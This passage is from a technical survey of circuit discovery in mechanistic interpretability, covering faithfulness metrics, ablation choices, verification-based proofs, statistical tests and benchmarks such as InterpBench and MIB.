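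The hardness results show that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can find the smallest circuit in every network. A practical method therefore has to give up the guarantee of smallest size, restrict the networks it handles, or take too long on some searches.

Proving that a circuit works on every input is a separate difficulty. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies a related problem that doesn't involve internal circuits: which input variables can be removed without changing a system's predictions. A digit classifier read images divided into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its predictions on 510 held-out images, but 15 were needed to preserve them on all 4.3 billion possible images. Simas could establish this without trying every image because the classifier was a decision tree with a known structure. For a general system described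 by a logical circuit, checking whether even one input variable can be removed is coNP-complete.

Adolfi and colleagues similarly point out that testing a circuit on known inputs is easier than guaranteeing that it matches the model on all inputs. This may partly explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset fail on other inputs.

### Proofs over a range of inputs

Hadad and colleagues replace tests on sampled inputs with proofs that cover a continuous range of values. They offer two guarantees:

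- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the model's for every input close to the chosen examples, with the removed parts fixed at constant values.
- **Patching robustness:** the circuit's output on the examples stays within the tolerance for every set of values that the removed parts could take on inputs in a given range.

To prove either one, they combine the model and the circuit into a single network and give it to a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. The circuit passes if the limits on the difference between the two outputs are within the tolerance.

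The two guarantees together can also make the greedy search more reliable. A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The cancelling pair violates this, because the circuit with neither head passes the test but fails when just one of them is added.

If the faithfulness test is monotonic, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. The search keeps a component only if removing it would break the current circuit. If any subset of the current circuit without that component were faithful, monotonicity would make the current circuit faithful without it too, which contradicts the test result.

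Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it requires both guarantees, its patching range includes its input range, and the removed parts can take values from different inputs at the same time. These conditions solve the cancelling pair problem by changing what counts as faithful. The adding head may now take its value from one input and the subtracting head from another, so their effects need not cancel. Removing both heads passes the test only if removing either one alone also passes.

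Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest circuit using blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Suppose a model needs head C and at least one of A and B. The blocking sets include {C} and {A, B}, so the smallest circuit is C with either A or B. In general, under a monotonic test, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one component from every blocking set. This problem is NP-complete, but existing solvers can often find the circuit. Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the circuit's size.

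### Results on small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four image datasets common in verification research: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images for guiding aircraft). The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, for the other three. The table compares greedy searches for input-robust circuits. "Robust" is the share of circuits from the sampling-based search that stayed within the tolerance over the whole input range.

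| Dataset | Size, sampling | Robust, sampling | Size, proof | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proof-based search accepted only removals that the verifier could certify, so every circuit it found was guaranteed to be robust. Comparing the two searches is more informative. Most sampling-based circuits failed, and robust circuits needed only 1 to 3 more components on average. The sampling-based search took less than half a second on average.

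The patching results were similar. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust to the full range of patches. The proof-based circuits were about the same size, except on MNIST, where they were smaller, with 17 neurons compared with 20 for zero ablation.

In another experiment that required both guarantees, some of the circuits found by greedy search were exactly as small as the lower limit from the blocking sets, so no smaller circuit could have met the guarantees. This is encouraging evidence that finding the smallest circuit isn't always hard in trained networks, at least when they are this small.

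These methods are still far from working on language models, mainly because current verifiers can't easily complete even one proof for a model that large. The number of checks is a smaller obstacle, since one check per edge in GPT-2 small would take about nine hours at a second each. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve.

It is also unclear which continuous range would be useful for text. A small change to a pixel still gives an image, but a small change to a token's vector usually gives a vector that belongs to no token. A proof over such a range could reject a circuit for failing on inputs that the model never receives, and it would not cover a paraphrase outside the range. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that the proof covers a fixed circuit, but the search may find a different circuit on a different dataset.

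## Faithfulness and the tests of a found circuit

Verifiers can't yet prove anything about a circuit in a language model, so researchers test circuits by experiment. They ablate everything outside the circuit, or the circuit itself, and measure how the output changes. The result can depend on what they remove and what they put in its place.

### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for their IOI circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the model runs with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and F(M) the average for the full model M. For a set of heads K, C∖K is the circuit without those heads.

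- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K inside C.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in C, there is a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

To be complete, a circuit must keep behaving like the model when the same set of components, K, is removed from both. Faithfulness is the special case in which K is empty. The minimality criterion lets the researcher remove a head's backups before removing the head itself, because a perfect backup would otherwise hide the head's effect.

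Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either one alone gives a logit difference of 3.

| Candidate | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Yes | No: without C₁, the candidate scores 0 and the model scores 3 | Yes |
| C₁ and C₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C₁, C₂ and an idle head | Yes | Yes | No: removing the idle head never changes anything |

The same thing happened with the real circuit. Its 26 heads fall short of the full model's logit difference of 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%. Wang and colleagues compared it with a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers, two of the induction heads and one duplicate token head. The naive circuit fell short by only 0.1, so it scores better on faithfulness. But when they removed random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, from both the full model and the naive circuit, the full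 model kept a much higher logit difference.

The 26-head circuit passed those two checks. But a greedy search for the most damaging K found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so neither is complete. In the minimality test, Wang and colleagues found a suitable K for each of the 26 heads, but some heads then changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the full model's value.

### Scores above 100% and misleading averages

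Researchers usually report faithfulness as a percentage, 100 × F(C)/F(M). Many first subtract the score of the fully ablated model, F(∅), from both terms, which gives (F(C) − F(∅))/(F(M) − F(∅)). This version is 0 when the circuit scores the same as the ablated model and 1 when it matches the full model.

Either version can exceed 100%. In the earlier example of two heads that cancel, removing the subtracting head raised the logit difference from 3 to 5, so a circuit without that head scores 167%. That circuit is no more faithful than one that scores 33%, because both differ from the full model's logit difference by 2.

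Real scores can be much further from the target of 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit of sparse features in Pythia-70m, and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Adding weaker features moved the scores slowly towards 1, though not steadily.

An average can also hide failures on single prompts. Here are two invented prompts:

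| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,100% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.05 | 588% |

If we divide the circuit's average by the model's average, the circuit scores a perfect 100%, although it is wrong by 1 on both prompts. If we instead average the percentages for each prompt, it scores 588%, because the second percentage comes from dividing by a number close to zero.

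In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness score depends on how it is averaged and varies widely between prompts. Wang and colleagues had divided the circuit's average performance by the full model's. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Reporting the spread and the worst cases along with the average would reveal this for ordinary prompts, though perhaps not for adversarial ones.

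### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLP blocks, separate head inputs, neurons, sparse features |
| What to ablate | Components, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value from another prompt, or noise |
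| Token positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven published studies, no two made all six choices the same way. The last two choices together determine what the test measures. Putting corrupted values into everything outside the circuit forces the clean signal to travel through the circuit. Putting clean values into the circuit's components during a corrupted run is also meant to reproduce the model's answer, but it lets the clean signal leave those components along edges outside the circuit.

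Miller and colleagues then re-tested three published circuits. The first was the IOI circuit, which had scored 87% when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of excluded heads with their means. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the excluded edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, and the median score was well above 100%. This was the most worrying result, because that test matches the published claim most closely. Scores fell when they used values from single prompts instead of means, or when they ignored token positions. Scores rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the means, and were higher for one order of the two names than for the other.

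The second was a hand-made circuit for the Python documentation task. Its original test ablated heads at every token position, replacing their outputs with values from other prompts. Restricting the circuit to the positions in its description changed the score greatly, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads, the circuit did significantly better with mean values than with values from other prompts.

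The third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing the excluded edges with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced the circuit's accuracy to 0%, well below the 33% expected from guessing, because the replacement values steered the model towards the other athlete's sport. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the full circuit.

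These results show that a figure such as 87% depends on the test as well as the circuit, not that the three circuits are wrong. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note that changing the ablation can also reverse the ranking of search methods. Their software library, CircuitKIT, runs six diagnostics and compares the circuit with matched baselines. This makes it easier to notice when a good result depends on the choice of test, but it also lets a researcher report only the best of six numbers.

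### Testing edges or whole components

A circuit is a set of edges, but researchers often test it at the level of components. In an edge-level evaluation, they ablate every edge outside the circuit, including edges that connect two components inside it. In a source-level evaluation, they ablate a component's output only if the circuit contains no edge out of that component. If it contains even one such edge, every later component receives that component's normal output.

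Suppose a circuit consists of an edge from A to B and an edge from B to the output. In the full model, A also has a direct edge to the output, and this edge accounts for most of the effect on the output. An edge-level test cuts the direct edge, so the circuit fails. A source-level test leaves the edge in place because A is one of the circuit's senders, so the circuit passes even though it omits the most important connection.

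The source-level test is more lenient because it restores edges outside the circuit. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head has 409 outgoing edges. If a circuit includes one of them, the test also restores the other 408, although only those that lead to the output or to another of the circuit's senders can affect the result. On Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that these extra edges inflated scores by up to 85 percentage points.

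Adding edges to a circuit doesn't always raise its score, because some edges may work against the right answer. The IOI circuit, for example, scored higher in the edge-level test than in the original test of whole heads. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for any circuit defined as a set of edges.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no single best circuit for a set of prompts, because the ablation partly determines the task. They recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name, since zero ablation removes that prediction from the rest of the model. They recommend mean ablation if the circuit only has to select between the names once the model is predicting one.

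Their clearest evidence comes from one of the small Tracr models on which ACDC had done poorly when it replaced edge values with those from other inputs. The model calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge gives an attention head only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zero destroys the information. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

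Conmy and colleagues searched with resample ablation but used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that matched the search's ablation method and made all three search methods in that comparison work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly. Yavuz's results also depended on the type of ablation, this time in a trained model. The neurons for questions about capitals mattered under zero ablation but hardly at all when their values came from other questions.

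One reply is that this dependence is harmless as long as researchers state the ablation. "These heads choose between the two names when the other heads take their average values from prompts with three unrelated names" is a precise, testable claim. Miller and colleagues also want researchers to describe their tests precisely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that once a researcher has fixed the interventions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error, finding the best explanation is an objective problem about the model.

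The reply is right, but it supports narrower claims than researchers often make, and it doesn't justify calling a subgraph "the IOI circuit" without qualification. Naming the ablation isn't enough either, because a mean over IOI-like prompts preserves the expectation of a name, while a mean over ordinary web text would remove most of it. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges, a researcher can also choose a task on which a favoured explanation wins, so disclosure can at most let readers see the choice.

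### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a standard replacement value. They argue that a component's importance should depend on the best performance the model could achieve without it. Their method replaces the component's output with the constant a\* that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_a(X), M(X)) over the task's prompts

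Here M_a(X) is the model's output on prompt X when the component always outputs the constant a, and L measures the difference between two outputs, for example by KL divergence. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" argues that ablation can damage a model's performance in two ways. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components need. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information, which makes later components respond to something that isn't in the prompt.

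For example, suppose a component outputs 0 on 90% of prompts and 10 on the rest, and a later unit switches on when it receives more than 0.5. Mean ablation always sends 1, so the unit is always on, which is wrong on 90% of prompts. Resample ablation sends the value from a random prompt, so the unit is wrong on 18% of prompts. Always sending 0 makes the unit wrong on only 10%, and no other constant does better. The errors that remain when sending 0 come from deletion, and the additional errors under the other two methods come from spoofing.

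Li and Janson prove that no replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss than the optimal constant. The average loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from many constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The proof doesn't cover values from a matched corrupted prompt, because these depend on the original prompt.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimally ablating the median component was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling a random prompt. Circuits with 1,000 edges that were optimised for optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than those optimised for mean ablation, and 32% lower than those optimised for values from matched corrupted prompts.

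Hand-made circuits also compare better with automatically found ones under optimal ablation. Under the other ablations, automated searches found IOI circuits with fewer edges and 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-made circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing had distorted the earlier scores. Their inference depends on the hand-made circuit containing the right parts, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to check.

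Optimal ablation works well for measuring how much prompt-specific information a component carries. It is less suitable for testing whether a circuit can do a whole task alone, because the constants can supply anything that is the same on every prompt, such as the expectation that a name comes next. The best constants also depend on which other parts are missing. Li and Janson therefore could not use the method inside ACDC, which would need new constants for every candidate circuit. The method has not become standard, and when Seth and colleagues defined faithfulness in 2026, they listed only zeros, means and resampled values as replacements.

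### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score doesn't show how likely a randomly chosen circuit would be to score as well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) addressed this with five statistical tests. Each test rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be very unlikely under it, using a significance level of 5%.

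In the first three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has an ideal property, so a circuit passes if the test does not reject that hypothesis. In the last two, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is not clearly better than random circuits, so a circuit passes if the test rejects that hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Distance of the observed share from 50% |
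| Independence | The scores of the model without the circuit are unrelated to the full model's scores | HSIC, a measure of dependence, compared with its value after shuffling the scores |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing at least 90% of useless edges | Share of useless edges whose removal matters less |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Share of 100 random circuits that are less faithful |
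| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Share of 100 random circuits whose removal does less damage |

To get examples of useless edges for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure the change in score. They repeat this up to 10,000 times and compare the results with the change from removing each real edge. Because they test many edges, they divide the 5% significance level by the number tested. If any edge fails, the circuit is not minimal.

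They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits from trained models. The induction circuit completes repeated sequences in a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit does the Python documentation task.

| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
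| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency: size of random circuits it beat, as a share of the model | – | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits outside it | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the whole model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The paper's main text says that it is, but an appendix says that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from useless ones.

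None of the circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the others did so on 3% to 10%. But the test measures only how often a circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model therefore fails, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest passes.

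The independence test is also demanding, because a circuit fails if the rest of the model retains even a weak trace of the task. Passing means only that the test found no dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses one. They used zero ablation to test the induction circuit but used values from corrupted prompts for the other three circuits from trained models, so the induction circuit's better results may partly reflect the different ablation.

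The sufficiency results are much more favourable. To pass, a circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit that large will still almost always lack some of the IOI circuit's 1,041 edges, so the result is good evidence that those edges matter as a group.

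The circuits still contained unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

In the necessity tests on IOI and greater-than, corrupting the entire model did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly found that the other heads made the model's answer worse once the IOI circuit was disabled. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

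### Causal scrubbing

All the tests so far check whether a subgraph matters, but not whether the researcher is right about what its parts do. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test both. The researcher states what information each component carries, then replaces the component's activation with one from a different prompt where that information is the same. If the explanation is right, the output should hardly change.

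For example, someone might claim that a neuron only detects whether a number is even. They can test this by running the model on a prompt with the number 8 and replacing the neuron's activation with its value on a prompt with 14. If the model's performance falls, the neuron must carry something else that the model uses. Components outside the proposed circuit can take their values from any prompt, because the explanation gives them no role.

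The procedure also has to keep different routes through the model separate. A head might carry one piece of information to a later head and another to the output, so the researcher needs to replace its value on one route without changing the other. Causal scrubbing does this by copying the head for each route. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, which makes the full procedure impractical for complicated explanations. GPT-2 small has about 10^17 routes from input to output, even if we count each head once and ignore token positions.

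Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as a search that uses a very simple form of causal scrubbing. Its hypotheses specify only whether a connection matters, not what information it carries. A researcher can therefore use ACDC to find a candidate circuit, then use causal scrubbing to test an interpretation of it.

Passing the test is informative only if the explanation is specific. A researcher could claim that every component depends on every detail of the prompt. That claim allows no replacements, so the output can't change and the explanation passes automatically.

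Another test uses interchange interventions, which replace an activation with one that should change the answer in a predictable way. The researcher then counts how often the model gives the predicted answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* prefers this test to faithfulness under ablation because it better distinguishes rival explanations. But two incompatible explanations can both score well, and a flexible enough method of matching the explanation to the model's activations can produce a high score even if the explanation is wrong.

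### Random circuits and matched parts

A simpler control is to compare a circuit with a random circuit of the same size. If the random circuit does just as well, there is little evidence that the original circuit's particular edges matter. Researchers should choose random edges that form paths from input to output, as Shi and colleagues did, because scattered edges are too easy to outperform.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) used random circuits as a control for circuits that copy an answer from a passage. With random circuits, the probability of the right answer fell to 4.5% in Vicuna, 8.1% in Llama-3-8B and 7% in Phi-3. Removing the found circuit also lowered accuracy on three other question sets more than removing a random circuit did.

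Random circuits also provide a baseline for faithfulness scores. *Query Circuits* (2025) studies circuits for individual prompts. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and ARC Challenge, random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on its faithfulness measure. A circuit that scored 0.2 there would be no better than a random one, although a reader might take the score to mean that it recovers a fifth of the behaviour.

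Beating a random circuit is still an easy test to pass, because most random parts of a model do very little. A stricter control uses parts that resemble the selected ones. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that represent whether something is animate. It compares removing the 20 top-ranked parts with removing either sets from other bands of the ranking or sampled sets. In GPT-2, removing the top set reduced accuracy to 1.9%, while removing the other sets left it at 87% to 93%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 4.6% and 91% to 93%.

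This makes it unlikely that removing just any similar set would have done as much damage. But the top set may not be specific to animacy, since parts that the model needs for every task would also pass this test. To rule that out, researchers would have to remove the same parts while the model does an unrelated task.

### Networks with random weights

Comparing a found circuit with random circuits from the same trained model tests the choice of parts. Running the search method on a network with random weights tests the method itself, by checking whether it reports a circuit even when there is no behaviour to explain.

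Conmy and colleagues made what they called reset networks by shuffling the weights in each attention layer and the constants added in each MLP block. Shuffling destroys what the model has learned but preserves properties such as the typical size of the activations in each layer. They then searched the reset version of the two-layer induction model for a subgraph whose output matched that of the original trained model.

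Every method Conmy and colleagues tried matched the trained model's output much more closely when searching the trained model than when searching the reset one. This is evidence that the methods respond to what the model has learned. But two of them also made some progress on the reset network: subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the components, and a method that ranks heads by their gradients. This was clearest when they replaced removed parts with zeros. Conmy and colleagues concluded that both methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

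*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this idea to other interpretability methods. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the thousands of comparisons involved. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive.

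The paper recommends several comparison models, which rule out different explanations:

- **A fully random network** shows whether the architecture and the search method could produce the result without any training.
- **A network with one randomised block** shows whether the result depends on what that block learned.
- **A partly trained version of the model** shows whether the result was already there before training finished.

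These comparisons can work with few random networks. If a circuit's score beats the scores of all B random networks, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough to get below 5%. Researchers need to choose the score carefully, though. A random network has almost no preference between the two names in IOI, so calculating the usual percentage would mean dividing by a number close to zero. Conmy and colleagues avoided this by comparing every output with that of the trained model.

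## Comparison with known circuits

Searching a network with random weights can show that a method responds to what a model has learned, but to check whether the circuits it finds are right, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. They have used circuits found by hand and small models built or trained to contain a chosen circuit.

### Circuits found by hand

Conmy and colleagues tested how well each search classified edges as inside or outside the published circuit. They ran each search at many settings and measured its true-positive rate (the share of the circuit's edges it found) and its false-positive rate (the share of all other edges it included). Plotting the first rate against the second gives a ROC curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect ranking of the edges and about 0.5 for a random one.

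On IOI and greater-than, ACDC had a larger area under the curve than subnetwork probing (the learned mask) and the method that ranks heads by their gradients. Its 68 edges for greater-than covered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit and included nothing from outside it. But Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, count 235 edges in the same circuit, so ACDC found only about 29% of them if the two counts are comparable.

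The false-positive rate can make a search look better than it is, because nearly all edges lie outside the circuit. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small as part of the IOI circuit. A search that returned 1,000 of these and 1,000 others would have a true-positive rate of 96% and a false-positive rate of only 3%, although half of the edges it returned would be wrong.

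The reference circuits also contain errors. Conmy and colleagues warn that they probably include unnecessary edges and omit more important ones. Shi and colleagues found that about half the edges in the greater-than circuit are dispensable, which supports the first part of this warning. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit mainly as classes of heads, so its list of edges depends partly on later researchers' choices. Geng and colleagues' version has 963 edges, not 1,041.

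When ACDC returns a head that Wang and colleagues didn't list, the comparison can't show whether ACDC or their list is wrong. Agreement between the two is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods trace back from the output by patching and can miss the same parts of the circuit.

### Circuits built into a model

Tracr's compiled models avoid human error because the program is known in advance. Conmy and colleagues used two of these models. One calculates the proportion of x's, and the other reverses a list, turning 0, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 0.

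The choice of replacement activations changes which edges belong in the circuit, as Miller and colleagues found for the proportion model. ACDC recovers these circuits perfectly with zeros and poorly with activations from other inputs, but this doesn't mean that zeros are better in general. Even with complete knowledge of the weights, there is no single correct list of edges until the researcher specifies the ablation.

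Compiled weights also look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses this with 85 transformers trained by gradient descent to follow Tracr circuits. Each head or MLP block in the compiled model has a counterpart in the trained one. Training rewards the new model when swapping a component's activation between two inputs has the same effect as the matching swap in the compiled model. It also penalises components outside the circuit if they affect the output. Another model follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

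This gives trained weights and a known answer, but the answer specifies components rather than edges. Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of each component, because the listed edges alone could leave out contributions the circuit needs. The training penalty probably also makes these models less redundant than ordinary ones, which would make their circuits easier to find. More generally, Bayat Makou and colleagues note concerns that results on synthetic models may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

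Both kinds of reference mostly test whether a method finds the right parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks don't test explanations of what those parts do, and builds a benchmark for such explanations on top of InterpBench.

### Can faithfulness pick out the better circuit?

If no reference exists, researchers usually choose between circuits by their faithfulness. Geng and colleagues tested this practice on ten InterpBench models and four hand-made circuits. They made rivals to each known circuit by swapping some of its parts for outside ones, from a single part up to 75% of them, while keeping the size the same. They then compared two measures:

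- the circuit's KL divergence from the full model on one set of prompts;
- how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts, with excluded edges taking their values from other prompts. For greater-than, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a later year.

When both measures used values from other prompts, they ranked two rival circuits differently in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs for the hand-made circuits and 0.7% to 16.3% for InterpBench. Some of these differences are trivial: in those involving the IOI circuit itself, the circuit with the better divergence did worse on the second measure by an average of 0.33 percentage points, which is one answer in 300 (100 prompts with three replacements each).

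Other disagreements were large. In one InterpBench model with zero ablation, the measures disagreed on 72% of comparisons with the known circuit, and the circuit with the better divergence matched 61 percentage points fewer answers on average. Here too, the ablation partly determined the result, because the second measure still used values from other prompts.

More worryingly, the measures disagreed in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of equally large circuits that real searches returned on the four hand-studied tasks, even without zero ablation. The searches used EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (subnetwork probing applied to edges). Faithfulness is therefore a useful but unreliable way to choose between similar circuits. Matching answers doesn't prove that a circuit has the right mechanism either, so these figures don't show how often faithfulness picks the wrong mechanism.

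### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares search methods on the same prompts and models. Its circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model performs the task well enough, and it has a private test set.

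Each method supplies circuits of up to ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark calculates each circuit's faithfulness, f, on the scale where 0 matches the fully ablated model and 1 matches the intact one. It then summarises the curve of f against size, k, in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If every circuit scored 1.5, the CPR would be 1.5, which looks better than the 1 for a perfect match, while the CMD would be 0.5. CPR is therefore useful for finding the parts that help the model produce the right answer, and CMD for finding all the parts that affect it. The benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so the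 two numbers usually describe different circuits.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known IOI circuit and measured the area under the ROC curve for its edges. The table compares the three results for IOI. Uniform gradient sampling is a learned-mask method from Li and Janson.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | ROC area, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
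| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across tasks and models, though several other methods were close. Ranking whole components did badly, partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing edges towards the circuit's size.

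The methods rank quite differently in the last column. Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but ranked the known circuit's edges worse than random scores did. EAP with mean ablation had poor CMD but the second-best recovery. The recovery results come from only one synthetic model, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it used fewer examples. Even so, a high rank for faithfulness is weak evidence that a method finds the right edges.

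### The 2025 shared task and later results

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to submit new methods to the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the scores from EAP-IG and changed how they turned them into a circuit:

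- **Bootstrapping** recalculates the scores on ten random resamples of the data and drops edges whose sign is uncertain. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges changed sign between resamples.
- **Ratio selection** reserves a set share of the circuit for edges that help the right answer, then fills the rest by absolute score.
- **Integer programming** replaces greedy selection. A solver looks for the set of at most k edges with the highest total score, and every component it uses must have an edge in and an edge out, apart from the graph's start and end.

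The gains were small. On the public test set, integer programming with ratio selection lowered the CMD for IOI from 0.0308 to 0.0294 in GPT-2 small but raised it from 0.0658 to 0.0760 in Gemma. In early tests, the solver achieved much higher total scores than greedy selection, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the edge scores themselves may be the weak point. Adding up separate scores also ignores interactions between edges, and a better solver can't fix that.

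Another team averaged the scores from several methods and achieved the best CPR in GPT-2 small on IOI, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. This means that its circuits favored the right name much more strongly than the intact model did. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, since the best method depended on the measure. Many entries also covered only some of the models and tasks.

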